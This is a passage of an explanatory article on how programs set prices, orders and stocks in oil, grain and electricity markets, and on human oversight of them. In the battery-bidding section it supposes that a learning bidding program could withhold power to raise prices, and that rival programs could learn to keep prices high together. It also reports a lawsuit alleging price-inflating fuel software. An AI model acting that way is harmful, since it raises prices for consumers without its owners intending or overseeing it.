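# Automated control of commodity markets and inventories, and human oversight of it

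## What do automated systems decide in commodity markets and supply chains?

Automated control of commodity markets and inventories is the use of computer programs to decide how much of a good firms produce, order and store, who gets it, and at what price. A commodity is a standardised good, such as crude oil, wheat, copper or electricity, whose units are interchangeable between sellers. This makes the trade easy to automate, because a program can compare offers on price, quantity, place and date alone. The programs range from a two-line reordering rule in a shop's stock system to software that computes electricity prices for a region. They "decide" only in the sense that their output takes effect unless somebody stops it. People still make many of the largest decisions, and the division of labour between people and programs varies between steps of the supply chain.

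### Markets and stocks

On a spot market, buyers and sellers trade the physical good at today's price for prompt delivery. A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a set quantity at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures in the United States. According to the CFTC's *Futures Market Basics*, most users are producers or consumers of commodities who want protection against price changes (hedgers), while speculators try to profit from those changes. Most holders close out their contracts before the delivery date, so far more oil is traded through futures than is physically shipped.

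Exchanges commonly match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of unaccepted bids and offers. The exchange's matching program takes the best price first and, among equal prices, usually the earliest order. Suppose the book for a crude oil contract holds offers to sell five contracts at $90.86 a barrel and ten at $90.88. If a refiner orders eight at no more than $90.88, the program fills the order with all five at the lower price and three at the higher. The cheapest remaining offer is now $90.88, so the market price has risen by two cents without anyone at the exchange choosing it.

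Inventory is the stock of a good that a firm holds between receiving it and using or selling it. Stock at the end of a day equals stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus sales, so it absorbs any mismatch between supply and demand until it runs out or storage is full. This buffer matters a great deal in oil. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) points out that new supply takes years to develop and drivers cannot quickly switch fuels, so a shock can require a large price change before supply and demand balance again.

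Futures prices also influence how much firms store. The EIA's *What drives crude oil prices* explains that companies build up stocks when futures prices rise relative to the spot price, and draw them down when a sudden shortage raises the spot price. For example, if oil costs $90 a barrel today and $95 for delivery in six months, and storage, insurance and interest come to $3, a firm with an empty tank can buy a barrel, sell a futures contract for it and lock in a $2 profit. If the spot price jumps to $97 while the futures price stays at $95, the same trade loses $5, and a firm that already has oil in storage does better to sell it.

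### A barrel of oil

Governments make much of the first decision, how much to extract. Xinhua reported in *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026) that seven members of OPEC+, the alliance of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries with Russia and other producers, agreed to hold their combined required output for December 2026 at about 31.01 million barrels a day. That total included 10.48 million for Saudi Arabia and 9.95 million for Russia. Their representatives met again on 29 November and disclosed no plans for 2027, the Associated Press reported in *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). Iraq's oil minister had just told reporters that the country was negotiating for a higher ceiling. States set these ceilings by bargaining, although software may run the pumps at a given field.

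The next decision is the price of the crude. Sales are usually based on price assessments, according to *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), a report on an inquiry by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Specialist firms collect reports from traders and publish an assessed price, usually at the end of each trading day. A supply contract then names a date and a formula, such as the assessment on the day of delivery plus 50 cents. People negotiate the formula, which then determines the price of each cargo. The Bundeskartellamt warns that a trader could shift an assessment by reporting selectively to these firms.

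Trading algorithms (programs that decide when and how to place orders on behalf of one participant) now enter most of the orders in many futures contracts. Physical oil trading is less automated. The trading arms of oil companies still use mostly traditional or partly automated methods, according to BCG, a consulting firm that has graded commodity traders by their degree of automation since 2019. Staff also largely decide where to ship a cargo. The basic test is whether the price at the destination exceeds the price at the origin by more than the cost of freight, insurance and delay. Software can make this calculation for every port in the world at once, but it cannot by itself determine whether a strait will still be open when the tanker arrives.

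At the refinery, a program does much of the choosing. Refiners worldwide use linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to limits when every relationship is proportional, as Concawe (2025), a research body of the European fuel industry, explains. Take an imaginary refinery that can distil 100,000 barrels a day and has 150,000 units of sulphur-removal capacity. A high-sulphur crude earns $7 a barrel and uses two of those units; a low-sulphur crude earns $4 and uses one. With x barrels of the first and y of the second, the program finds the largest value of

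7x + 4y, subject to x + y ≤ 100,000 and 2x + y ≤ 150,000.

The most profitable mix is 50,000 barrels of each crude, for a profit of $550,000. Running only the crude with the higher profit per barrel would use up the sulphur-removal capacity at 75,000 barrels and earn $525,000. The calculation also gives a shadow price for each limit, which is the extra profit from one more unit of the limited resource. One more unit of sulphur removal is worth $3 and one more barrel of distilling capacity is worth $1. A manager who can fund only one expansion can compare these values with the cost of each.

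Real models are much bigger. Concawe's model of European refining, which treats the whole region as one plant, has more than 6,500 variables and nearly 7,000 equations. Chevron built a similar tool to choose raw materials and plan production at seven refineries, and *Optimizing Chevron's Refineries* valued it at close to $1 billion a year. Planners still supply the data and examine the results, and Concawe holds them responsible for both.

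The last decision is what to charge at the pump, though the filling station controls only its own margin. *From well to pump* (Kuik, Lis and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the price of diesel in the euro area. In late February 2026 an average litre cost €1.63, of which crude oil made up about €0.38, refining €0.13, and distribution, fuel duty and value added tax the rest. The station's margin is only part of the distribution share. By the first week of April, with war in the Middle East, the litre cost €2.18 and the crude in it €0.73.

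German pump prices changed four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day by early 2024, according to the Bundeskartellamt. Such frequent changes suggest that stations use a pricing algorithm, a program that sets or recommends a seller's posted price, though the counts alone do not show what made each change. Plaintiffs in a California class action allege that BP, Walmart and other fuel sellers used such software to push prices up, according to TechSpot's *Gas stations accused of using AI to inflate fuel prices* (2026). The state can also limit a seller's pricing decisions. Since 1 April 2026, German stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*.

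### A bag of flour

Farmers decide how much wheat to plant months before they know what price it will fetch. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* describes a Kansas farmer who sells wheat futures to guard against a fall in price before the harvest. If the farmer sells futures at $6 a bushel and the price drops to $5, the crop brings in $5 a bushel and the futures contract gains $1. Local prices never track the futures price perfectly, so the protection is slightly inexact. A miller, who fears a rise in price, can buy futures for the same reason. Farmers and millers typically make the decision to hedge themselves, though they may trade on an exchange where many trades are automated.

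The miller then sells flour to a supermarket chain. Buyers and sales staff usually negotiate the wholesale price and delivery terms, which may hold for months. After that, much more of the process is automated. Each sale at the checkout reduces the chain's computerised stock count, and a forecasting program estimates sales for the coming days. An ordering program then works out how many cases each shop needs and orders them from a warehouse, where other software assigns them to lorries. The order has to allow for lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. A shop that sells 12 bags a day and waits three days for a delivery needs at least 36 bags on the shelf or on the way, plus some extra for a busy weekend.

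A supermarket's head office sets the shelf price, with or without a pricing algorithm, and may not change it for weeks. When flour runs short, the price stays the same and the shelf empties, so the first shoppers to arrive get the flour, whereas a shortage of crude oil pushes the price up within minutes until some buyers drop out. The amount a supermarket orders therefore does much of the rationing that price does on an exchange.

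### How the programs choose

The simplest automated systems follow fixed rules that someone wrote in advance, such as ordering two cases when fewer than ten bags remain, so anyone who can read the rules can predict what the system will do. An exchange's matching program is also this kind of system, even though it runs much faster.

In mathematical optimisation, people write down an objective function, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and the limits the system must respect. A solver then finds the best combination. In the refinery example above, the solver calculated the figure of 50,000 barrels of each from the margins and capacities, without anyone specifying it. The figure would change if the margins or capacities did.

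Other systems learn from data or practice a policy that maps situations to actions. One method is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The Japanese firm Yokogawa (2023) reported that such a program had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for almost a year before the plant's owner officially adopted it. AI also runs a crude distillation unit in regular operation at a refinery in Kawasaki, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The job involves 930 sensors and 24 key operating factors, and the company adopted AI partly because experienced operators were becoming scarce.

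A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools and makes decisions over many steps. An agent told to keep a shop stocked with flour might read suppliers' emails, compare offers, place an order and follow up on a late delivery, without anyone listing those steps beforehand. In commodity trading, BCG finds that agents can handle parts of the administrative work behind a trade, but fully autonomous trading remains theoretical. BCG attributes this more to regulation, the speed of markets and the need for human judgement than to any single technical obstacle.

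Working systems often combine these methods. A supermarket may feed a learned forecast into an optimiser and then apply a fixed rule that no shop receives more than one pallet of any product. If a shop receives 400 bags when 40 would have been enough, the fault could lie in any of the three. A person could check the rule by reading it, the optimiser by finding which limit was binding, and the forecast by testing how it responds to altered inputs.

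### What people do

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an automated system. In the most hands-on arrangement, a person approves each decision. For example, a program proposes ordering 40 cases, and a buyer accepts the figure, changes it to 30, or rejects the order. Changing or rejecting a proposal is called an override.

Having people approve every decision becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. A chain with 500 shops and 20,000 items in each has ten million stock positions. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 3,500 people an eight-hour day. Firms in this position let the program act while people supervise it and can intervene, typically reviewing only the cases the system flags as unusual. BCG places the most advanced commodity traders, mainly hedge funds along with some utilities and newer technology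 firms, near this stage, with algorithms trading and humans overseeing them.

People can also step back further and set only the objective and the limits. A trading firm might fix the largest loss it will accept in a day and leave every order within that limit to the program. The choice of objective then largely determines the results. An ordering program built to minimise waste will leave more shelves empty than one built to avoid lost sales, and inspecting individual orders later will not reveal that anybody made that choice.

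The formal role may differ from the role in practice. A buyer who has to approve 2,000 proposals in a morning formally approves each one but has time to examine only a few.

### One firm or a whole market

Control also depends on whom the program acts for. A trading, pricing or ordering program acts for one firm, which picks the objective and can switch the program off without stopping the market. The program's reach is limited because customers may go elsewhere and rivals may respond. The firm controls its own bids, prices or orders, but it influences the market price only to the extent that its size allows.

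A market-clearing algorithm takes all bids and offers and computes which are accepted and at what price. The simplest version is a call auction, which the CFTC's *Futures Glossary* describes as collecting orders over a set period and then matching them. An order book, by contrast, displays standing prices continuously. Many electricity markets use more elaborate clearing methods. The operator controls the rules of the calculation but not the bids. Each participant controls its own bid and must accept the result. No single buyer can override the price, and an operator who switches the program off immediately needs another way to allocate the good. A mistake in the clearing program can misprice every trade in the auction, whereas a mistake in one firm's ordering program may leave that firm with too much flour.

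The two are not always clearly separate. A price assessment does not itself clear a market, but many contracts refer to it, so an error by one private publisher can spread across an industry. Programs that act for separate firms can also react to one another and produce a market outcome that none of their owners chose. Nobody can switch off the whole interaction, because each owner controls only its own program.

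For each of these systems, it matters whether the people responsible can understand how it makes decisions well enough to recognise a bad one, and whether they can correct it in time without making things worse. They may be able to do one but not the other. An exchange official can halt a trading program without knowing why it was selling. A shop manager may know that the computer ordered 400 bags of flour because a school fair doubled last week's sales, but have no authority to change the order.

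## How does an algorithm set the price of electricity?

Electricity is the clearest example of a program setting a commodity's price. In Europe's day-ahead electricity auction, buyers and sellers submit orders for all of the next day, and one calculation determines which orders are accepted, how much power crosses each border and what everybody pays. On an oil exchange, by contrast, the price moves as orders are matched one at a time.

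The grid needs such a calculation because it can't store electricity the way a tank stores oil. At every moment, power stations and other suppliers must feed in exactly as much power as users draw and the lines lose. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the generators, which slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers, and a large imbalance can black out a region. Batteries and reservoirs help, but they act as users while filling and as suppliers while emptying, so supply and demand must still balance with them included.

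Markets approach this balance in stages. The day-ahead auction produces a plan, intraday trading revises it as forecasts change, and grid operators correct the remaining errors in real time with reserve plants.

### The clearing problem

For each period of the next day, the market-clearing algorithm looks for the largest value of

(value of accepted bids) − (cost of accepted offers).

The value of a bid is the quantity multiplied by the highest price the buyer would pay, and the cost of an offer is the quantity multiplied by the lowest price the seller would take. The objective therefore ranks buyers by what they bid, which is not necessarily a fair way to share scarce power. The algorithm can consider only solutions in which supply plus imports equals demand plus exports in each zone, and the flow on each line stays within its capacity.

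In a simple example with two zones, zone A has 200 megawatts (MW) of wind power on offer at €10 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Zone B has 200 MW of gas power on offer at €70 per MWh and 150 MW of demand from buyers who would pay up to €200 per MWh. The line between the zones can carry up to 100 MW. The best solution is to send 100 MW of wind power to zone B and run 50 MW of gas power there.

The price in each zone is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. In zone A, wind could supply it for €10. In zone B, gas would have to supply it for €70 because the line is full. One more megawatt of line capacity would let wind at €10 replace gas at €70, so the line's shadow price is €60.

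Buyers in B pay 150 × €70 = €10,500 for the hour. The gas plant receives €3,500 and the wind farm €1,000. The remaining €6,000 (the 100 MW flow times the €60 price difference) is congestion revenue, which goes to the grid operators.

Widening the line changes the results unevenly:

| Line capacity (MW) | Wind used (MW) | Gas used (MW) | Price in B | Production cost | Buyers pay | Congestion revenue |
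|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | €70 | €4,500 | €10,500 | €6,000 |
| 120 | 120 | 30 | €70 | €3,300 | €10,500 | €7,200 |
| 149 | 149 | 1 | €70 | €1,560 | €10,500 | €8,940 |
| 151 | 150 | 0 | €10 | €1,500 | €1,500 | €0 |

Up to 149 MW, each extra megawatt of line capacity saves €60 in production cost, but buyers pay the same price because gas still sets it. Once the line can carry all 150 MW, the price in both zones is €10 and the shadow price of the line is zero. The last two megawatts of capacity save only €60 in production cost but cut the buyers' bill by €9,000. Almost all of that reduction comes out of congestion revenue, so an owner who depended on that revenue would lose money by completing the line.

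### Euphemia

Europe's day-ahead auction solves a much larger problem of this kind with an algorithm called Euphemia. The auction covered 27 countries and 77 price zones in 2025, according to the *CACM Annual Report 2025* from the NEMO Committee, the joint body of Europe's designated power exchanges. Trades totalled about 1,900 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.9 billion megawatt-hours. The exchanges normally close their order books at noon on the day before delivery and pass the orders to Euphemia. Grid operators supply the network's limits.

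In much of Europe, those limits are more complicated than a single capacity for each border. Power spreads over every available path, so operators estimate what share of each exported megawatt will flow over each critical line. Suppose 30% of the power sold from France to Germany flows over a Belgian line with 300 MW of spare capacity. That line alone limits the sale to 1,000 MW. An average session in 2025 included about 10,100 such constraints.

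Euphemia maximises what its developers call economic surplus, the sum of buyers' gains, sellers' gains and congestion revenue. In the example above, with the 100 MW line, the surplus consists of €19,500 for the buyers, nothing for the sellers and €6,000 of congestion revenue. The European total averaged €11.8 billion a session in 2025. This figure is a poor measure of what the auction adds to the economy, because buyers who need power at any price bid the maximum that the rules allow. The calculation then counts the full difference between that maximum and the actual price as a gain.

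### Orders that cannot be split

A thermal power station may cost thousands of euros to start and may be unable to run for only one hour at a time. Its owner can submit a block order, which covers several periods at one limit price. In the simplest form, Euphemia must accept the whole block or none of it. Owners can also link blocks, so that Euphemia accepts one only if it accepts another, or group them, so that it accepts at most one.

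These orders can produce results that look like mistakes. Suppose buyers want 100 MW in one hour and would pay almost anything. Sellers offer 60 MW at €20 and 100 MW at €60, and buyers can take part of either offer. A power station also offers a block of 50 MW at €40. Without the block, the market uses all of the €20 power and 40 MW of the €60 power, so the price is €60. The station's order is rejected even though its owner asked for only €40.

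If Euphemia accepted the block, only 50 MW of the cheapest power would be needed. The price would fall to €20 and the station would lose €20 on every megawatt-hour. The auction's rules forbid that result, so Euphemia rejects the block. Production would cost €3,000 with the block and €3,600 without it, but no single price makes the cheaper solution acceptable to everyone. Many electricity markets in the United States instead run the plant and cover its loss with a separate payment.

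Exchanges call such an order "paradoxically rejected". In 2025 Euphemia rejected about 13 such blocks a session, out of roughly 6,000 submitted, and the forgone gain averaged about €61,000. That is tiny compared with the value of the auction, though it reached €1.4 million on the worst day. The few firms whose blocks are rejected bear all of it.

Blocks also make the calculation hard because each one adds a yes-or-no choice. Thirty blocks allow more than a billion combinations, and the number of combinations for 6,000 blocks has more than 1,800 digits. Without blocks and a few other special orders, standard software could solve the problem directly, according to PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), written by the group of exchanges that developed the algorithm.

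Euphemia avoids checking every combination of blocks by ruling out large groups at once. PCR PXs give a small example. The algorithm first solves the problem as if it could split every block, and finds a surplus of 3,500. No valid solution can exceed that, because removing a restriction never makes the best result worse. It then takes a block that this solution splits and tests both rejecting and accepting it. Rejecting the block gives a valid solution worth 3,050. Accepting it gives 3,440, but no set of prices fits, so the algorithm excludes that combination and searches nearby. It finds a valid solution worth 3,200. The one remaining branch cannot exceed 3,100, so the search ends.

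### Time limits and quarter-hours

In practice, the search may run out of time before it finishes. The exchanges allowed Euphemia 17 minutes until autumn 2025 and have allowed 30 minutes since. Euphemia finds one workable solution quickly and uses the remaining time to improve it. In March 2025, the exchanges began to publish the most surplus that a longer search could still have added. That figure averaged about €25,000 a session and never exceeded €245,000.

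The published solution is therefore very close to the best one in total surplus, but individual prices in the two solutions could differ more than that suggests. In the two-zone example, a change that altered production cost by €60 moved €9,000 between buyers and line owners. Swapping one accepted block for another can likewise shift a zone's price while hardly changing total surplus.

Time limits also make results harder to reproduce. Euphemia runs several calculations in parallel, so two runs on the same data may reach different points before time runs out. In tests on 2025 data, such runs agreed on an average of 98.8% of the values compared. When Euphemia measures time in computing steps instead of seconds, agreement rises to 100%. Anyone checking a disputed price needs that setting, because otherwise a different result might only reflect how busy the computer was during each run.

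The longer limit came with a switch from hourly to 15-minute products, which the exchanges made because output such as solar power can change within an hour. If a solar farm's output falls steadily from 80 MW to zero between six and seven in the evening, it averages 40 MW over the hour. If the owner sells 40 MW for the whole hour, the farm produces on average 30 MW more than it sold in the first quarter-hour and 30 MW less in the last. With 15-minute products, the owner can sell 70, 50, 30 and 10 MW for the successive quarter-hours.

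The exchanges had planned to start in June 2025 but moved the first trading day to 30 September, according to HUPX's *Market Coupling Steering Committee Aligns on Revised Go-Live Date for 15-Minute MTU* (2025). Participants on many exchanges can still submit hourly orders, which Euphemia matches against quarter-hour orders. The hourly price is the average of the four quarter-hour prices.

The amount of order data roughly quadrupled. The average time to a first workable solution rose from between two and three minutes in earlier years to 5.9 minutes after the switch, and the longest took 16.9 minutes. When the NEMO Committee reran the last quarter of 2025 with simpler orders in place of linked and grouped blocks, the first solution arrived 25% sooner. That probably overstates how much those blocks slow the calculation, since replacing them also removed their interactions with other orders.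 Still, each option that exchanges give power station owners takes up calculation time that everybody shares. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, must approve changes to the algorithm's methodology and expects to rule on the latest proposal by 21 January 2027, according to VERT's *ACER to decide on changes to the methodology* (2026).

### The failure of 25 June 2024

The coupled auction depends on every exchange delivering its orders on time. On 25 June 2024, EPEX SPOT, a large power exchange, failed to do so. SDAC (2024), the partnership of exchanges and grid operators that runs the auction, traced the failure to a software upgrade that cut customers off from EPEX SPOT's trading system at 10:08. Staff deactivated the upgrade, but the system remained too slow to use. They alerted the other exchanges at 11:30, and all of them moved the noon deadline to 12:20. At 13:05,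 with no time left, the partners declared a "partial decoupling", meaning the auction went ahead without EPEX SPOT.

The other exchanges reopened their order books for 15 minutes, and Euphemia calculated prices from the orders that remained. EPEX SPOT later held separate auctions for Germany, France and four neighbouring markets and published the results at 15:06. The Nordic and Baltic countries, whose rules require them to stay together, left the European auction as a group and received prices from their own auction at 17:40.

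Germany thus had two prices for the same power on the same day, €492.04 per MWh on EPEX SPOT and €103.01 on Nord Pool, an exchange that had stayed in the coupled auction there (Molteni, 2024, *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue*). The French price was €2.96 on EPEX SPOT and about €106 on Nord Pool. Germany's day-ahead price averaged about €79 in 2024, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

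The two-zone example explains most of this. EPEX SPOT's separate auctions had no cross-border capacity, so its French sellers could not export their surplus power and its German buyers had to rely on expensive local plants. In the coupled auction, a smaller set of orders could use all the available cross-border capacity. A trader told Molteni that the German price was "not reflecting reality". The exchange maintained in its *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) that its prices correctly reflected the orders received. Both can be right, because a price calculated correctly from part of the market's orders reflects only that part.

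The fallback relied on people working quickly, and they made errors. The first warning to the market left out some of the affected Nordic zones. The office that auctions cross-border capacity when coupling fails received a list naming the wrong cables and didn't get the correct one until 13:16. Grid operators paid about €990,000 in compensation to firms that held long-term rights to use the affected connections. EEX, an exchange that settles power futures against these auction prices, had to review whether the day's prices were suitable (EEX, 2024).

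The incident did not endanger the grid. It was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 sessions since 2014, and there were none in 2025. A slower, more cautious upgrade at one exchange might have prevented the failure, but inspecting the algorithm more closely would not have, because Euphemia worked as designed.

### Trading up to delivery

After the auction, forecasts change and power stations break down, so firms adjust their positions through continuous intraday trading, which works like the order book for crude oil described earlier. A shared system matches orders across borders as long as the connecting lines have spare capacity. It does not calculate the best outcome for all orders together, and each trade has its own price.

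In this market, firms' own algorithms trade with one another. Suppose a wind farm has sold 100 MWh for delivery at six o'clock, and a new forecast predicts it will produce only 92. Its program compares the cheapest offers for the missing 8 MWh with the charge it expects to pay for falling short, and buys if that costs less. It may split the purchase to avoid pushing up the price, then reprice any unfilled orders as delivery approaches. Other firms' programs react to those orders and to the same weather forecast.

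The shared system handled about 10.6 billion orders in 2025, or about 335 a second on average. People could not have entered orders that fast, so programs must have placed most of them, but the number of orders is not a measure of how much energy algorithms traded.

Reported trades also rose by 148%, from 208 million in 2024 to 515 million in 2025, according to a summary of the NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025*. The energy traded grew by only 38%, from 207 to 287 TWh, so the average trade shrank from about 1 MWh to 0.56 MWh. If the average had stayed the same, there would have been about 288 million trades in 2025. Growth in the energy traded therefore accounts for roughly 80 million of the 307 million additional trades, and smaller trades account for the other 227 million.

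Shorter products could explain most of that shrinkage. A firm that sells 1 MW for an hour makes one trade of 1 MWh, but selling the same power in quarter-hours takes four trades of 0.25 MWh. If firms kept trading the same number of megawatts at a time, moving about a quarter of the energy from hourly to quarter-hourly products would be enough to produce the fall in size. Hungary, Poland, the Baltic states, Italy and Greece all extended their use of 15-minute intraday products during 2025, and the NEMO Committee attributes much of the growth to these products. Programs that split orders more finely may also have contributed. The average trade had already shrunk by about a tenth between 2023 and 2024. In either case, the market grew by much less than the 148% rise suggests.

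The extra traffic strained the system, and the exchanges responded with faster software and limits on the load from individual exchanges. Trading also halted across the whole market five times in 2025, for between 10 minutes and more than eight hours. None of the five halts came from a trading algorithm running wild:

- In January, a member of staff at one exchange halted the market by mistake during a call about a different problem.
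- In September, a network fault after maintenance caused the longest outage.
- In November, an early network change caused one outage, and a test of the disaster-recovery site caused another.
- In December, a system ran out of storage space, and a badly configured monitor gave no warning.

### How battery software bids

Batteries earn money from differences in price between hours, and those differences have grown. The average gap between a day's highest and lowest day-ahead prices is about five times what it was in 2020, according to ACER's *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026). Solar power makes electricity cheap at midday, and gas plants often set the price in the evening.

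A typical bidding program for a battery starts with a price forecast. It then solves an optimisation problem to find when to charge and discharge to maximise sales revenue minus the cost of purchases and battery wear. The schedule must stay within the battery's power and storage capacity and account for the charge carried over from one period to the next.

Suppose a battery operator buys 20 MWh at noon for €20 per MWh and loses a tenth of it in storage. The operator sells the remaining 18 MWh in the evening for €110 per MWh, and each megawatt-hour sold causes €10 of wear. The profit is €1,980 − €400 − €180 = €1,400. The operator would break even at an evening price of about €32 per MWh.

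The lowest sensible offer may be much higher than that, because energy sold now can't be sold later. If the forecast price is €150 at eight o'clock, the program should not sell its last megawatt-hour for €110 at six. The optimiser accounts for this by giving stored energy a shadow price, which becomes the basis of the offer. A high offer from a battery can therefore reflect a forecast of higher prices later.

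The program must then turn its plan into orders. If the noon purchase and the evening sale are separate orders, the sale may go through without the purchase, and the owner would then have to deliver energy the battery does not have. Linked blocks can reduce this risk by making the sale conditional on the purchase. Euphemia's developers are working on a "storage order" designed for batteries. If owners could submit the battery's limits and losses, Euphemia could choose the hours using everyone's actual bids, and the owner's price forecast would matter less.

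After the auction, the program keeps revising the plan. Suppose the battery has sold its 18 MWh for six o'clock at €110 per MWh, and the intraday price for that hour then drops to €80 while the price for eight o'clock rises to €120. The program can buy back the first sale and sell the later hour instead, making three trades for one physical delivery. This brings in another €40 per MWh, or €720 in total, without any extra charging.

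Some programs learn a bidding policy by reinforcement learning instead of solving a fixed problem. They practise in a simulated market, with profit as the reward. A program trained on a replay of past prices learns to bid as if it can't affect prices, but if the simulated prices respond to its bids, it can learn that selling less sometimes increases profit.

For example, a large fleet of batteries might be able to sell 100 MW in an evening hour. If it sells everything, it displaces the most expensive gas plant, the price falls from €110 to €70 per MWh, and the fleet earns €7,000. If it sells only 80 MW, the gas plant keeps running and the price stays at €110. The fleet then earns €8,800 and has 20 MWh left for another hour. A human trader could work this out too, but a learning program might learn to hold back power without anyone at the firm intending it. A small battery has no such incentive,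 and its trading tends to narrow the gap between cheap and expensive hours. Programs at rival firms might also learn to keep prices high together, which research on fuel pricing has examined more closely.

It is unclear whether learned bidding has raised electricity prices in practice, and market prices alone are not enough to find out. Daily price swings have grown, but this is weak evidence because the spread of solar power and the shortage of flexible supply would widen them anyway. An investigator who found a battery holding back power in an expensive hour would still need to know what its software had forecast for later hours. With that forecast and the software's objective function, the investigator could calculate what the stored energy was worth to the owner and compare it with the offer.

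## What have trading algorithms changed in oil, grain and metal markets?

Futures markets provide better evidence than electricity markets on how trading algorithms affect prices. CME, the largest US futures exchange group, records whether a person or an automated system submitted each order, and the CFTC can compare those records with price movements. Some types of algorithm tend to steady prices, while others tend to amplify price movements.

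### What the programs do

An execution algorithm carries out a large order that somebody has already decided on. Suppose an airline wants to buy 600 crude oil contracts, or 600,000 barrels. A single order of that size would drive the price up, so the algorithm might buy ten contracts a minute for an hour. This gives sellers time to post new offers and usually steadies the price.

Some execution algorithms trade a fixed share of the market's volume, and these can make a fall in prices worse because they sell faster as volume rises. A program set to sell 10% of volume sells 100 contracts a minute when the market trades 1,000, and 500 a minute when a panic raises volume to 5,000.

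A market-making algorithm offers to buy and sell at the same time. It might bid $90.84 for a barrel of crude and offer to sell at $90.86. If both orders are filled, it earns two cents a barrel, or $20 on a 1,000-barrel contract. When it has bought more than it wants to hold, it lowers both prices to attract buyers and put off sellers. In ordinary trading, its orders absorb small surges of buying and selling.

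The danger for a market maker is trading at an old price. If a pipeline shuts and oil is suddenly worth $92, a program still selling at $90.86 loses $1,140 on each contract, as much as it earns from 57 successful round trips. When market-making programs detect unusual risk, they therefore widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop quoting, so the next large order moves the price further.

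Trend-following programs buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. A common rule is to buy when the average price of the past 20 days exceeds that of the past 100. This amplifies price moves, but it can also bring the price more quickly to a level that the news justifies. Stop orders, a much simpler tool, can have a similar effect. A stop order to sell at $89.90 takes effect only when the price falls that far, and the resulting sale may push the price down to the next trader's stop. In a study of crude oil and two financial contracts in the CFTC's *Research Papers*, Fett and McPhail found that stop orders trade more often on volatile days, sometimes at prices well away from the trigger price.

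News-trading programs compare an announcement with what traders expected. If analysts forecast that US oil inventories would rise by two million barrels and the official figure shows a fall of three million, the program buys within milliseconds. If it has read the figure correctly, the price reaches its new level sooner but does not necessarily move further. If it has misread a headline, other traders have to reverse the move.

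### How much trading is automated

In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) measured the automated share of trading on CME's exchanges in two periods, each lasting two years and starting in November. Each trade has a buyer and a seller, so a trade between a program and a person counts as half automated.

| Contract | Automated share, 2014–16 | Automated share, 2016–18 | Trades automated on both sides, 2016–18 |
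|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 60.4% | 69.4% | 49.9% |
| Natural gas | 63.3% | 69.9% | 50.9% |
| Copper | 53.2% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Gold | 65.0% | 67.6% | 50.2% |
| Wheat | 53.1% | 62.2% | 39.2% |
| Live cattle | 46.1% | 60.4% | 37.0% |
| Soybeans | 47.9% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Corn | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.0% |

Their earlier comparison, covering 2012 to 2016, also found less automation in grain and livestock than in currencies and government bonds, according to the CFTC. Another staff report, summarised by the CFTC (2019), covered 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018. It found that the share of orders placed automatically rose in every commodity market. These orders were smaller than manual ones and spent less time waiting for a match.

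"Automated" covers any order that software generates or manages, so the airline's 600 contracts would count as automated even though a person chose to buy them. *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, Gizmodo's article on that report, read the term more narrowly, to mean that hardly any human was involved. The report's figures show how orders reach the exchange but little about who made the decision. They also stop in 2018, so they are a poor guide to today's shares.

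Haynes and Roberts also found that automated buying and selling that cancelled out within a minute made up about 52% of large traders' volume in crude oil. A market maker would trade this way, unlike a firm betting on the price of oil over the coming months.

### Have prices become wilder?

In 2018 CFTC staff tested whether sharp price moves were becoming more common, using 2.2 billion transactions from 2012 to 2017 in 16 futures contracts covering farm products, energy, metals and finance. Giancarlo (2018), *Remarks of CFTC Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo before the Women in Derivatives*, describes the method. For each contract, staff calculated the volume-weighted average price for each minute and measured the percentage change over every three-minute window. They then kept the 100 largest moves.

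The CFTC (2018) reported that those 100 moves did not become consistently more frequent or larger over time, and that they tended to coincide with volatile periods and news. If markets had become less stable, the later years should have had more of these moves or larger ones. Giancarlo concluded that the research did not support the belief that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, had made markets less stable.

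The test is convincing for moves that last several minutes but could easily miss shorter ones. Suppose crude oil trades at $90, plunges for three seconds and recovers. If 5% of the minute's trading takes place during the plunge, at an average of $88.50, the average for the minute falls by only 7.5 cents. US crude oil futures had moved fully to electronic trading in 2006, so a study that begins in 2012 also cannot detect a change that came with that switch. A link between a price move and news does not rule out a role for algorithms, because they can enlarge a move that news started.

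The 2019 report found that automation increased steadily each year while the volatility of end-of-day prices did not. This is evidence against the claim that more automation always makes prices more volatile. But wars and harvests also affect volatility, and closing prices don't show moves that reverse within the day.

According to the CFTC, research suggests that the 2006 switch to electronic trading led to a huge increase in trading within the day by financial firms, which improved the efficiency of crude oil prices and the market's liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price). A separate study of corn and soybeans found that volatility depended on the mix of traders as well as on surprises in official crop estimates, according to the CFTC. So the effect of who is trading can vary between markets, and the benefits seen in crude oil may not carry over to cattle.

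### The 60 to 70 per cent estimate

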